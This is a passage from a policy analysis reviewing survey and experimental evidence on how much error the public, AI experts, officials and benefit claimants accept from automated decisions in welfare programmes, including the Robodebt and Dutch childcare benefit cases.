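The access-fraud survey randomly varied the name of the programme. Democrats and independents gave similar answers whatever the name, but Republicans would accept about 3 ineligible recipients per 1,000 eligible ones for "welfare", 16 for SNAP and 107 for unemployment insurance. Republicans' answers imply paying a claim only if the chance that the claimant is eligible is at least about 99.7% for "welfare", 98% for SNAP and 90% for unemployment insurance. By those thresholds, a claimant with a 95% chance of being eligible would get unemployment insurance, but not SNAP or "welfare".

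Jilke and Bell attribute the gap to stereotypes that the word "welfare" calls up. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since SNAP and unemployment insurance help different people for different reasons, and someone could want a separate limit for each. But no agency runs a programme called "welfare", so none can use the answer of 3 to set a limit for an actual benefit. The figures also come from small parts of the sample, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

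The public looks more divided when a poll asks about the trade-off without giving numbers. Change Research's *The Fraud Prevention vs. Access Debate* (2026) reports a January poll that asked 1,348 registered American voters whether to put fraud prevention or access first. Nine in ten Republicans chose preventing fraud even if it reduced access, while 74% of Democrats chose access even if some fraud continued. A Republican who would accept 107 ineligible recipients and one who would accept none could both have picked fraud prevention, so the poll can't show how far apart the two parties are on any real proposal.

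Gaduh, Hanna and Olken (2024), in *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*, surveyed more than 28,000 administrators and 19,000 beneficiaries of social programmes in Indonesia. Merely mentioning corruption lowered respondents' view of a programme's success as much as a drop of more than 26 percentage points in the aid distributed. The respondents were not members of the general public, but the result suggests that a consultation may get stricter answers if it opens with a page about fraud rather than a page about refusals.

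### Telling people about the errors

*Citizen ReConnect, Cultural Biases and Administrative Burdens* (Belardinelli and Lodge, 2026) tested whether 2,329 people in the UK would change their minds about a policy if they learned what errors it would cause. Some read about a plan to add requirements for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The others read about a plan to drop the means test for legal aid in divorce and domestic abuse cases. Participants learned about one, both or neither of two consequences, then rated their approval of the plan from 1 to 5.

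| What participants learned | Stricter Universal Credit | Easier legal aid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| The good effect only (fewer wrongful payments for Universal Credit, fewer wrongful refusals for legal aid) | 3.66 | 3.60 |
| The bad effect only (more wrongful refusals for Universal Credit, more wealthy recipients for legal aid) | 3.38 | 2.94 |
| Both effects | 3.30 | 3.17 |

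Belardinelli and Lodge conclude that an increase in either kind of error reduces support, and that a fall in the other kind doesn't make up for it. Their evidence is stronger for legal aid than for Universal Credit. Approval clearly fell, by half a point, when people learned that more wealthy people would get legal aid. None of the changes for Universal Credit was statistically significant, including the fall after people learned that eligible claimants would lose out.

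The experiment can't show that the British public minds wrongful payments more than wrongful refusals, because the two errors appeared in different programmes and "wealthy claimants" is a more provocative phrase than "eligible claimants". The Universal Credit plan also included drug screening and more frequent health assessments, and people may have strong views on those regardless of the errors they cause. Belardinelli and Lodge suggest another explanation, that years of news coverage had given people firmer opinions about Universal Credit than about legal aid.

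Participants' broader values predicted their answers on Universal Credit better than the information did. Approval of the stricter process was 0.44 higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of support for authority and rules, and 0.26 lower for each extra point on a scale of egalitarian views. Political party mattered much less once the researchers took these values into account. This fits Kahan and colleagues' argument that people's views about risk often express their idea of a good society. An agency that publishes error rates may therefore not bring people closer to agreement.

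### Whether people want a human involved

Findings differ on how much the public values human involvement in decisions. In the experiment by Horvath and colleagues, it had a small effect compared with accuracy and cost, and did little to make people more willing to accept a system with other faults, such as inaccuracy. When officials had much discretion over parking permits, participants liked a 25% human share slightly better than none, but a 75% share did not increase their approval. They may have worried about favouritism.

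In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) showed 1,213 American adults five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme, varying nine features at random. Participants found the proposals more acceptable when those affected would get notice, an explanation, a hearing and a human in the process. Accuracy had the largest effect on how efficient they judged a proposal to be, while the policy area had the largest effect on whether they judged it fair or acceptable.

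The findings conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Horvath and colleagues asked people which of two systems they preferred, and everyone had to choose one even if they disliked both. Haim and Yogev asked whether a proposal was acceptable. Someone might choose the more accurate of two systems and still think that neither should decide a claim without a hearing.

The range of values tested for each feature also affects how important it appears. Horvath and colleagues compared 80% accuracy with 99%, a drop from one wrong decision in five to one in a hundred. If the least accurate system had been right 95% of the time, accuracy would probably have looked less important and human involvement more important. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a medical study that found human involvement and explanations mattered more than accuracy, but its participants saw accuracy described only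 in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a doctor. A ranking of features by AMCE therefore applies only to the options tested in that experiment.

It is also unclear what "25% of the decision" by an official means, since the official could decide one file in four or contribute a quarter of the judgment in every file. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach instead described what the official does. Participants preferred an official who always made a separate assessment, but rated one who usually followed the algorithm no differently from an official working alone. This suggests that the public may accept a good deal of delegation as long as a person keeps the final say, but it does not show whether that person would catch mistakes.

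#### Preference or belief

People may prefer a human decision-maker for its own sake or because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes. Bansak and Paulson tried to separate these reasons in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*. About 9,000 Americans chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for decisions on bank loans and pretrial release. Each decision-maker's profile gave the rate of loan defaults or crimes, along with the rates of wrongful refusals or detentions for white people and for minorities.

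When humans and algorithms performed equally well, participants on average preferred humans. This preference came from a large group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of roughly the same size believed the opposite and tended to prefer algorithms, though a little less strongly. Both groups wanted much the same performance from humans and algorithms.

Participants seem to have let their own beliefs influence their choices, even though the profiles gave them the figures. If so, some of what looks like low tolerance for automation is doubt about those figures. Fairness between groups also affected their choices, but it wasn't a high priority. A legislature may have good reasons to protect equal treatment more strongly than the average respondent would.

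Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment expected an official alone and an algorithm alone to be about equally accurate, yet they rated the algorithm as less fair. Adjusting for expected accuracy hardly changed that gap. The same adjustment removed much of the fairness advantage of the official who always made a separate assessment, so people seem to have liked that arrangement largely because they expected better decisions. They may object to an algorithm that nobody can override for a different reason, such as having no one to reason with.

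#### Efficiency and control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that people can welcome automation and also feel less in control because of it. They gave about 1,200 people in the UK scenarios on tax, welfare and bail. When a scenario described AI doing routine work with clear benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

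Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three dangers: the government might become unable to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions properly, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them. Each warning raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and brought trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

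Wuttke and colleagues think this could happen over time, as early efficiency gains win support that fades when the public notices the dangers. The experiment shows that warnings change attitudes right after people read them, but it is weaker evidence about attitudes over years of use. The scenarios also didn't say what an agency might do about the dangers. A claimant who reads that AI decisions are hard to challenge might react differently if told that a caseworker must hear every appeal within two weeks.

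Several of these studies covered appeals, with similar results. Removing appeals sharply reduced support for permit systems, people found proposals with a hearing more acceptable, and warning people that AI decisions are hard to challenge lowered their trust. It could therefore be a mistake for an agency to promise human involvement in every case while making appeals slow or difficult. But the evidence comes mostly from visas, parking, policing, courts and loans. Since Haim and Yogev found that the policy area makes a large difference, an agency should ask the same question about the benefit it administers before relying on these answers.

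### Where the measurements go wrong

#### Hypothetical answers

Respondents in these surveys could accept 192 ineligible recipients, or demand that there be none, without losing a benefit or paying higher taxes because of their answer. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people regularly say they would pay more for things than they actually pay, and that the gap may be larger for public goods. People's stated tolerance for error could also differ from their actual tolerance.

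Researchers can make the answers a little more serious by attaching a price. The access-fraud survey also asked whether people would pay extra tax for the policy they preferred. According to Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility*, people who favored asking for fewer documents were more likely to say they would. The tax was hypothetical too, but asking about it reminded people that the policy would have to be paid for.

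Some answers may also be careless. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites research suggesting that only about 80% of participants in conjoint experiments choose consistently. Researchers can check for this by repeating the first pair of profiles at the end with their positions swapped. Someone who always clicks on the left will choose a different system the second time.

#### Vague errors and confusing percentages

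Belardinelli and Lodge told participants that stricter rules would exclude "a number of eligible claimants". One participant may have imagined a few dozen people and another a hundred thousand. If they disagreed about the policy, we can't tell whether they had different risk tolerances or just different numbers in mind.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons designed a clearer question for a UK study of software that helps social workers decide which children may be at risk. Participants first learn that out of every 100 children referred, social workers alone miss 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each imaginary tool reduces each of these numbers by a stated amount, from 0 to 10. These counts separate the two kinds of error and give all participants the same starting point.

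A survey question about a percentage increase in errors can be read in two ways. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of 100,000 entitled applicants, and a survey asks whether people would accept 20% more wrongful refusals in return for a faster decision. A respondent who reads this as a relative increase expects the rate to rise from 5% to 6%, with 1,000 more people refused. If the agency takes the answer as permission for an increase of 20 percentage points, the rate could reach 25%, with 20,000 more people refused. The choices that Dong and colleagues offered, with 5 to 30% more claims wrongly rejected, need care for the same reason. A question that gives both totals, such as 5 and 6 people out of every 100, avoids the problem.

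#### Who answers

Most of these researchers recruited people from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Hadziomerspahic, Kolstoe and Dundas (2025) link the growing use of such samples in environmental surveys to falling response rates and the high cost of methods such as postal surveys. They ask whether estimates of what people would pay differ between these samples and random samples of the population.

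A panel that matches the population on age, sex and ethnicity can still be unrepresentative, because its members are comfortable enough online to fill in forms for money. If they are also more relaxed about automation, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns they may be, the survey will overstate public support. It will also miss many of the people who find an online benefit claim hardest to complete. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample didn't match the population even on sex and age, since 63% were men and only about 9% were 55 or older.

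The age of the surveys also matters. Horvath and colleagues collected their responses almost three years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. Participants today might value a human official either more or less highly.

#### Averages and majorities

The average of 192 doesn't necessarily show what most Americans accept. If 60 out of 100 respondents accepted no ineligible recipients and the other 40 accepted 480 each, the average would still be 192, even though most respondents rejected any increase. Something like this may have happened in the access-fraud survey. Route Fifty reports that 1,021 respondents would vote against asking for fewer documents and 941 would vote for it.

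An AMCE can hide a majority preference in the same way, because it combines which option people prefer with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer full automation and choose a system with a human official 45% of the time, depending on its other features. The other 40 always choose the system with a human official. Systems with a human official then win (60 × 0.45) + (40 × 1) = 67 out of 100 choices, even though most people slightly prefer full automation.

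That isn't necessarily a fault. Bogiatzis-Gibbons mentions the defence that the AMCE correctly shows how a feature changes the overall share of choices. An agency might also want strong preferences to count for more, especially if the people who hold them have more at stake. But it should know that it is doing this. Publishing the full spread of answers would help, for instance by showing what share of respondents would accept 50, 100 or 200 ineligible recipients for every 1,000 eligible people let in.

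## What AI experts and officials accept

Officials, and rarely the public, set the limits on AI autonomy. They usually take advice from people who build or study AI, and their own risk tolerance affects the limits whether or not anyone asks about it. Researchers have surveyed both officials and AI experts, though mostly about AI in general. There is also a record of how officials responded when they were told that an automated system they ran was making mistakes.

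### Beliefs and weights

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of experts and the public. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the researchers had answers from 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant read 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to administering justice. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100% to +100%.

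| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit. This difference in beliefs could exist even if both groups had the same risk tolerance.

Brauner and colleagues looked for a second gap using regression, which estimates how overall value changes with perceived risk when perceived benefit stays the same, and vice versa. Among experts, each extra point of benefit was associated with 0.623 points more value, and each extra point of risk with 0.195 points less, so benefit weighed 3.19 times as much as risk. For the public, the weights were 0.703 and 0.361, a ratio of 1.95. An expert and a member of the public who agreed on how risky and how useful a system was might therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it. This gap in weights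 is closer to a difference in risk tolerance.

The gap in beliefs seems to matter much more. With all ratings in percentage points, the two regression equations are:

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives about −20, almost the same as the public's own average. On these averages, experts who rated the risks and benefits as the public does would like AI about as little as the public does. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own −4. Experts give risk less weight, but they also start from a lower baseline, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

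This is only arithmetic on averages, and it doesn't show that changing someone's beliefs would change their verdict. People may rate a technology as both dangerous and useless because they dislike it.

The gap in weights is also uncertain. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, the weight on risk was nearly the same in both groups, 0.483 for experts and 0.504 for the public. With only 119 experts, the figure of 0.195 has a margin of error that runs from about 0.08 to 0.31, so the experts' ratio of 3.19 could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.

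#### Scenarios closer to public decisions

The overall averages cover scenarios ranging from self-driving cars to the destruction of humanity. The scenarios in which AI decides something about a person are more useful here.

| In ten years, AI... | Risk: experts / public | Benefit: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| administers justice in legal matters | 39.5% / 64.6% | 22.2% / −26.0% | −12.3% / −43.3% |
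| decides who gets an important loan | 29.0% / 42.1% | 21.2% / −13.4% | −17.4% / −32.9% |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56.3% / 58.0% | −2.3% / −29.7% | −21.8% / −45.5% |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 50.0% / 52.8% | 19.4% / −10.4% | −5.6% / −28.7% |
| decides on medical treatments | 12.8% / 45.9% | 55.1% / 5.8% | 38.5% / −15.1% |

The experts also disliked all of these except medical treatment. For hiring and for independent decisions in general, the two groups saw almost the same risk and disagreed mainly about the benefit, so an agency that responds to public doubts with more safety statistics may not be addressing the main disagreement. However, each participant rated only 15 scenarios, so each expert average here is based on about 25 people.

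The experts were also a convenience sample. The researchers emailed about 450 AI academics, starting with their own contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 were from Germany and 93 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from age, gender or academic employment. The wording of the risk question makes this problem worse, because it was about risk to the participant personally. A researcher with a steady salary could truthfully report little personal risk from automated loan decisions.

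None of the scenarios concerned benefits, and none gave an error rate or a human alternative. An agency can reasonably expect its technical advisers to see more good in a system than the public does, but it can't use this study to work out how much risk they would accept in return. Even if it could, experts' lower concern would not be a reason to loosen the limit, since expertise gives them no special authority on questions of value.

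#### American comparisons

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of about 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts. Respondents rated 18 large-scale risks, including discrimination, financial meltdown and human extinction. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did. Voters were also more inclined to slow AI development down, and experts to maintain or accelerate it.

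The two groups agreed much more about who should manage the risks. More than half of each wanted international treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations to do so, and only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave most of this to technology companies. The experts worried less than voters but were, if anything, less willing to let developers regulate themselves. The experts had all published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 such people the researchers emailed took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

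A larger Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, found the same pattern. Among AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Yet majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI and still want strict limits on it, so an agency shouldn't infer an expert's preferred limit from their optimism.

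### What officials say they would delegate

For *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 local officials in the United States in October 2020. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was +45% for using AI to plan for natural disasters, +18% for responding to emergency calls and −32% for decisions about prison sentences. Officials who had used AI themselves were more supportive of most uses.

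Net support was also −25% for using AI to hire and promote local officials, the only use on the list aimed at the respondents themselves. Similarly, 39% of officials supported self-driving cars as a policy more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, while only 10% were more willing to ride in one than to support the policy. Horowitz and Kahn suggest, as one possible explanation, that officials may have been keeping an open mind as regulators. The gap would also fit officials accepting risks for other people that they wouldn't take themselves. That possibility matters for benefits systems, because the ministers responsible for them are unlikely ever to depend on them for rent.

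Local elected officials have since become warier. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Across the two surveys, 55% favoured stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions. However, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. If that is still true, many of the people who would approve limits on AI autonomy would be relying on someone else's account of the risk.

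#### Staff who handle cases

There is less evidence about caseworkers, and much of it concerns tasks other than decisions. *Why do civil servants delegate empathic engagement with clients* reports a choice experiment in which 300 German civil servants each made several choices about handing contact with citizens over to AI. The AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most to them; efficiency gains also mattered, but less. This is mildly reassuring, since saving staff time is usually the official reason for automating.

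Public employees also tend to prefer AI as an assistant. *AI adoption in public administration* found this preference among both managers and staff for internal management tasks, and the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes Italian civil servants who saw AI as adding to their roles rather than replacing them. This preference may reflect concern for their own jobs as well as caution on behalf of claimants.

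A field experiment in child protection shows that AI can work well as an assistant. In *Better Together?* (2025), teams deciding which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for randomly selected families. Across 4,681 cases, children's wellbeing improved when the teams had the score. The workers still made every decision, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if the score decided alone.

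Many staff already use AI without waiting for a rule. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In the seven EU countries, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Most of this use was for emails and documents. Staff in social welfare and housing used AI least of any profession, at 53%. Nearly 70% of them were concerned about bias, compared with about half of those in technology jobs.

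The public employees who work closest to claimants may be among the more cautious. But the survey had only 188 respondents from social welfare and housing, all recruited online, and it didn't ask about letting AI decide cases. An agency that consulted only its technology department when setting its limit would probably hear from its least cautious staff.

No study appears to have given officials and claimants the same choice between a faster decision and fewer wrongful refusals. In surveys, officials have said which uses of AI they approve of, or what would persuade them to hand over a task. We can't tell from their answers how large a rise in the wrongful refusal rate they would accept for a decision one week sooner, or whether it is larger or smaller than the rise claimants would accept.

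### Robodebt

The other source of evidence is how officials have acted, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it automated decisions about hundreds of thousands of people.

Between 2015 and 2019 the welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The system spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

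Suppose someone spends half the year, 13 fortnights, on unemployment benefit with no earnings, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. They earn A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would flag A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit, although everything they reported was true. Anyone with irregular work could get the same result. This is a correlated error, one fault that produces the same mistake in many cases.

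The agency then asked the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the agency could raise a debt based on the average alone. At the scheme's height it sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it used to send in a year. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

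Government lawyers warned officials in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that averaging income to calculate debts didn't fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. It kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In its 2023 report the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the proposal put to Cabinet had stated that no change in the law was necessary.

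### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €15,000 and was missing proof of a few hundred euros might have to repay all €15,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

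From 2013, a risk model helped select which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and sent the highest-scoring applications to an official, who got no explanation of the scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

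The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many with low incomes or from migrant families. Some lost their homes. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority's methods the same year. Managers disregarded Palmen's advice, and more than two years passed before the government began to put things right on any significant scale. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

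Robodebt removed most of the human checking, whereas the Dutch system kept an official in the process. That official offered little protection, because the model flagged people as suspicious without giving reasons and the rule turned small mistakes into huge debts. How much harm an agency will accept depends on the whole procedure, of which the degree of autonomy is only one part.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) proposes judging welfare systems by who bears the cost of a false positive, such as an honest claimant being flagged. In a system designed to support people, the state bears it. In both scandals the claimants did, because the agency demanded the money and left them to prove they didn't owe it. An agency may worry little about its error rate when someone else pays for the errors. If the agencies had been required to keep paying benefits until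 an official proved the debt, the same error rate would have taken staff time and money, and they would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

### What governments choose to build

Scandals are extreme cases, and ordinary choices matter too. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) examine the US federal government's 2025 AI inventory in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, a commentary for Georgetown University's Beeck Center. Agencies listed 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier. They argue that a significant share of these uses look for fraud, non-compliance and other problems, while people eligible for federal benefits miss out on more than $140 billion a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard.

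The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. With 8,000 to 10,000 claims per staff member each day, people can read only a tiny fraction of them. By contrast, Sidhu and Merluzzi describe a Wisconsin department that used AI to shorten the wait for licences to work as nurses, builders and in other occupations. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period.

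This fits the idea that officials mind wrongful payments more than wrongful refusals, but the evidence is weak. Roughly half of recent federal AI uses fall into a category that covers personnel and office buildings as well as fraud, and Sidhu and Merluzzi don't say what share is for fraud. An inventory also counts a small pilot as one use, the same as a system that screens millions of claims.

### Why conduct is a poor measure of tolerance

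This evidence does not establish that officials have a high tolerance for wrongful refusals, since a limited budget, a false belief or a nervous minister could lead them to act the same way. Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with has the same weakness.

First, budget pressure can lead an agency to let a system refuse more claims alone, even if nobody cares any less about claimants. In the earlier example with *β* at 4, the system could refuse a claim alone only when the chance of entitlement was below 5%. If staff cuts triple the cost of sending a claim to a caseworker, from 0.2 to 0.6, that threshold rises to 15%. An outsider who didn't know about the cuts would calculate that the agency considered a wrongful refusal only 1.33 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Researchers who study why agencies adopt AI take such pressures seriously. Interoperable Europe's *Factors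 influencing perceived adoption* (2024) presents a survey of 576 public managers in seven countries about factors including perceived budget, in-house expertise, leadership support and support from national government.

Ignorance has a similar effect. Ministers who believed Robodebt was lawful and mostly accurate had not accepted the risk of 433,000 people facing unlawful claims, because nobody had told them about it. Each warning weakens this excuse. Officials who carried on after the 2017 ruling had either decided the harm was tolerable or deliberately avoided finding out about it. I doubt claimants would see much difference between the two.

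Political pressure to stop fraud is stronger than pressure to prevent wrongful refusals, because fraud cases make headlines, while people wrongly refused are scattered and may not know that others have the same problem. In 2013, Dutch news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming benefits they weren't entitled to led politicians to demand tougher action, and the tax authority responded. Caseworkers and managers still had targets to meet, even if they privately found the results intolerable.

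Officials' behaviour can also change after a scandal. In an experiment in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that members of the public were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm or a human expert when it matched a stereotype about a group. They didn't find this pattern in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and they suggest that the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials' conduct before 2019 is a doubtful guide to what even the same officials would accept now. Anonymous surveys would be a better guide if they gave officials the error rates and waiting times and asked them the same question as claimants.

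## What benefit claimants and people on low incomes accept

In three experiments with 3,249 participants in the United States and the UK, Dong and colleagues compared how benefit claimants and non-claimants weighed faster decisions against fewer wrongful refusals. Claimants were somewhat less willing to let AI decide, and non-claimants didn't expect this difference.

### AI or a public servant

#### The United States, February 2022

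The first experiment had 987 participants, who matched the American population on age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth said they were claiming welfare benefits. For each of the 36 combinations of time saved and added errors, participants gave an answer from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half (506) answered from their own position, and the rest answered as if they belonged to the other group.

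Those who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. The paper's coefficients imply that each week saved raised people's willingness to use AI by about 3.5 points out of 100, while each extra percentage point of wrongful refusals lowered it by about 1.45. Dividing 3.5 by 1.45 gives 2.4.

Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI. By the same arithmetic, that gap is about as large as the effect of four more wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, or of saving a little under two weeks less. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points and was widest when the AI saved little time and added few errors.

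Only about 106 claimants answered for themselves, so the figure of 5.9 is not very precise. In an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) call the American results exploratory because they had not registered their predictions and analyses in advance.

#### The UK, September 2022

The second experiment had 1,462 participants, 48% of whom were receiving Universal Credit, the benefit it dealt with. In the scenarios, a public servant took four weeks to decide a claim, and an AI program was zero to three weeks faster but made 0 to 20% more wrongful refusals. Participants who answered for themselves accepted an increase of 5 percentage points in wrongful refusals for each week saved, twice the American rate. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI program in all 20 combinations of speed and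 error, by 5.7 points on average.

In the combination where the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, so people slightly preferred the human. The exchange rate of five points for a week describes how people weighed speed against errors. An agency would misuse it by assuming that people would accept an AI system that saves one week and adds five points, because the time saved also has to make up for their preference for a human.

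In the UK data, each week saved raised willingness by about 9.6 points, and each extra percentage point of wrongful refusals lowered it by about 2 points. If claimants were 5.7 points less willing in every combination, their average answer would be about 42 when the AI and the public servant perform equally, compared with about 48 for non-claimants. The table shows roughly how many added wrongful refusals, in percentage points, would bring each group's average to 50, where it favours neither the AI nor the public servant.

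| Weeks saved | Exchange rate alone | Non-claimants | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

The average claimant would accept about one more wrongful refusal per 100 applicants if decisions came a week faster, and the average non-claimant would accept about four more. The exact numbers are unreliable, since the real gap between the groups varied from 0.1 to 8.7 points. Still, the disagreement seems to matter most for systems only slightly faster than the staff they replace.

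### One AI system or another

In December 2024, Dong and colleagues asked each of 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between two AI programs 30 times, with no option to pick a human. Participants read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly refused 30% of applicants. The programs had waits up to 50% shorter and a chance of wrongful refusal up to 50% higher. The table gives some of the average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which are the changes in the probability of choosing a program, in percentage points.

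| Change from the public servants' performance | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 10% shorter | +1 | +6 |
| Wait 30% shorter | +7 | +12 |
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 | +19 |
| Wrongful refusals 10% higher | −12 | −11 |
| Wrongful refusals 30% higher | −35 | −39 |
| Wrongful refusals 50% higher | −58 | −64 |

For each 1% cut in waiting time, claimants would tolerate 0.2% more wrongful refusals, compared with 0.3% for non-claimants. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did and errors about 9% less weight, so they tolerated fewer wrongful refusals because they valued speed less, not because they minded errors more.

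This is a little surprising, since people short of money seem to have the most to gain from a quick decision. Careless answers can't fully explain it, because they would have shrunk both weights by a similar proportion. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

How the researchers identified claimants may also matter. In the UK experiment, a claimant was someone currently receiving Universal Credit, and the American claimants were probably mostly receiving benefits too. People already receiving a benefit can be patient about an imaginary application. Someone waiting for a first payment might care much more about getting a decision a week sooner. Someone wrongly refused benefits would probably count as a non-claimant in these studies, despite knowing better than most people what a wrongful refusal does.

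### What non-claimants think claimants want

The answers participants gave from the other group's position show how well the two groups understand each other. In the UK experiment, these participants earned three pence for each answer within five points of the other group's actual average. There were 20 combinations, so they could earn up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee.

| Experiment | Claimants guessing non-claimants' willingness | Non-claimants guessing claimants' willingness |
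|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 4.8 points too low | 6.4 points too high |
| UK, 2022 | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) | 4.2 points too high |

The UK result is stronger than the American one. In the American experiment, both groups guessed wrong by similar amounts, and the claimants' figure was uncertain because so few took part. The UK experiment had many more claimants, and the researchers had predicted that non-claimants would guess badly. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess noticeably better.

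The 2024 experiment suggests that non-claimants overestimate how many wrongful refusals claimants would accept in exchange for faster decisions. They thought claimants would accept 0.4% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in waiting time, but claimants would accept only 0.2%, and non-claimants themselves 0.3%. Non-claimants seem to have assumed that people who need money will put speed first. Claimants correctly guessed the non-claimants' rate of 0.3%, though they underestimated how much errors mattered to non-claimants.

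A sympathetic official could easily make the same mistake and push for speed, believing claimants want it. Dong and colleagues mention laboratory research in which people who have power, or feel that they do, struggle to see other people's point of view. They also cite sociologists who argue that marginalised groups have more reason to learn how dominant groups think. Either idea would fit these results, but the experiments tested neither.

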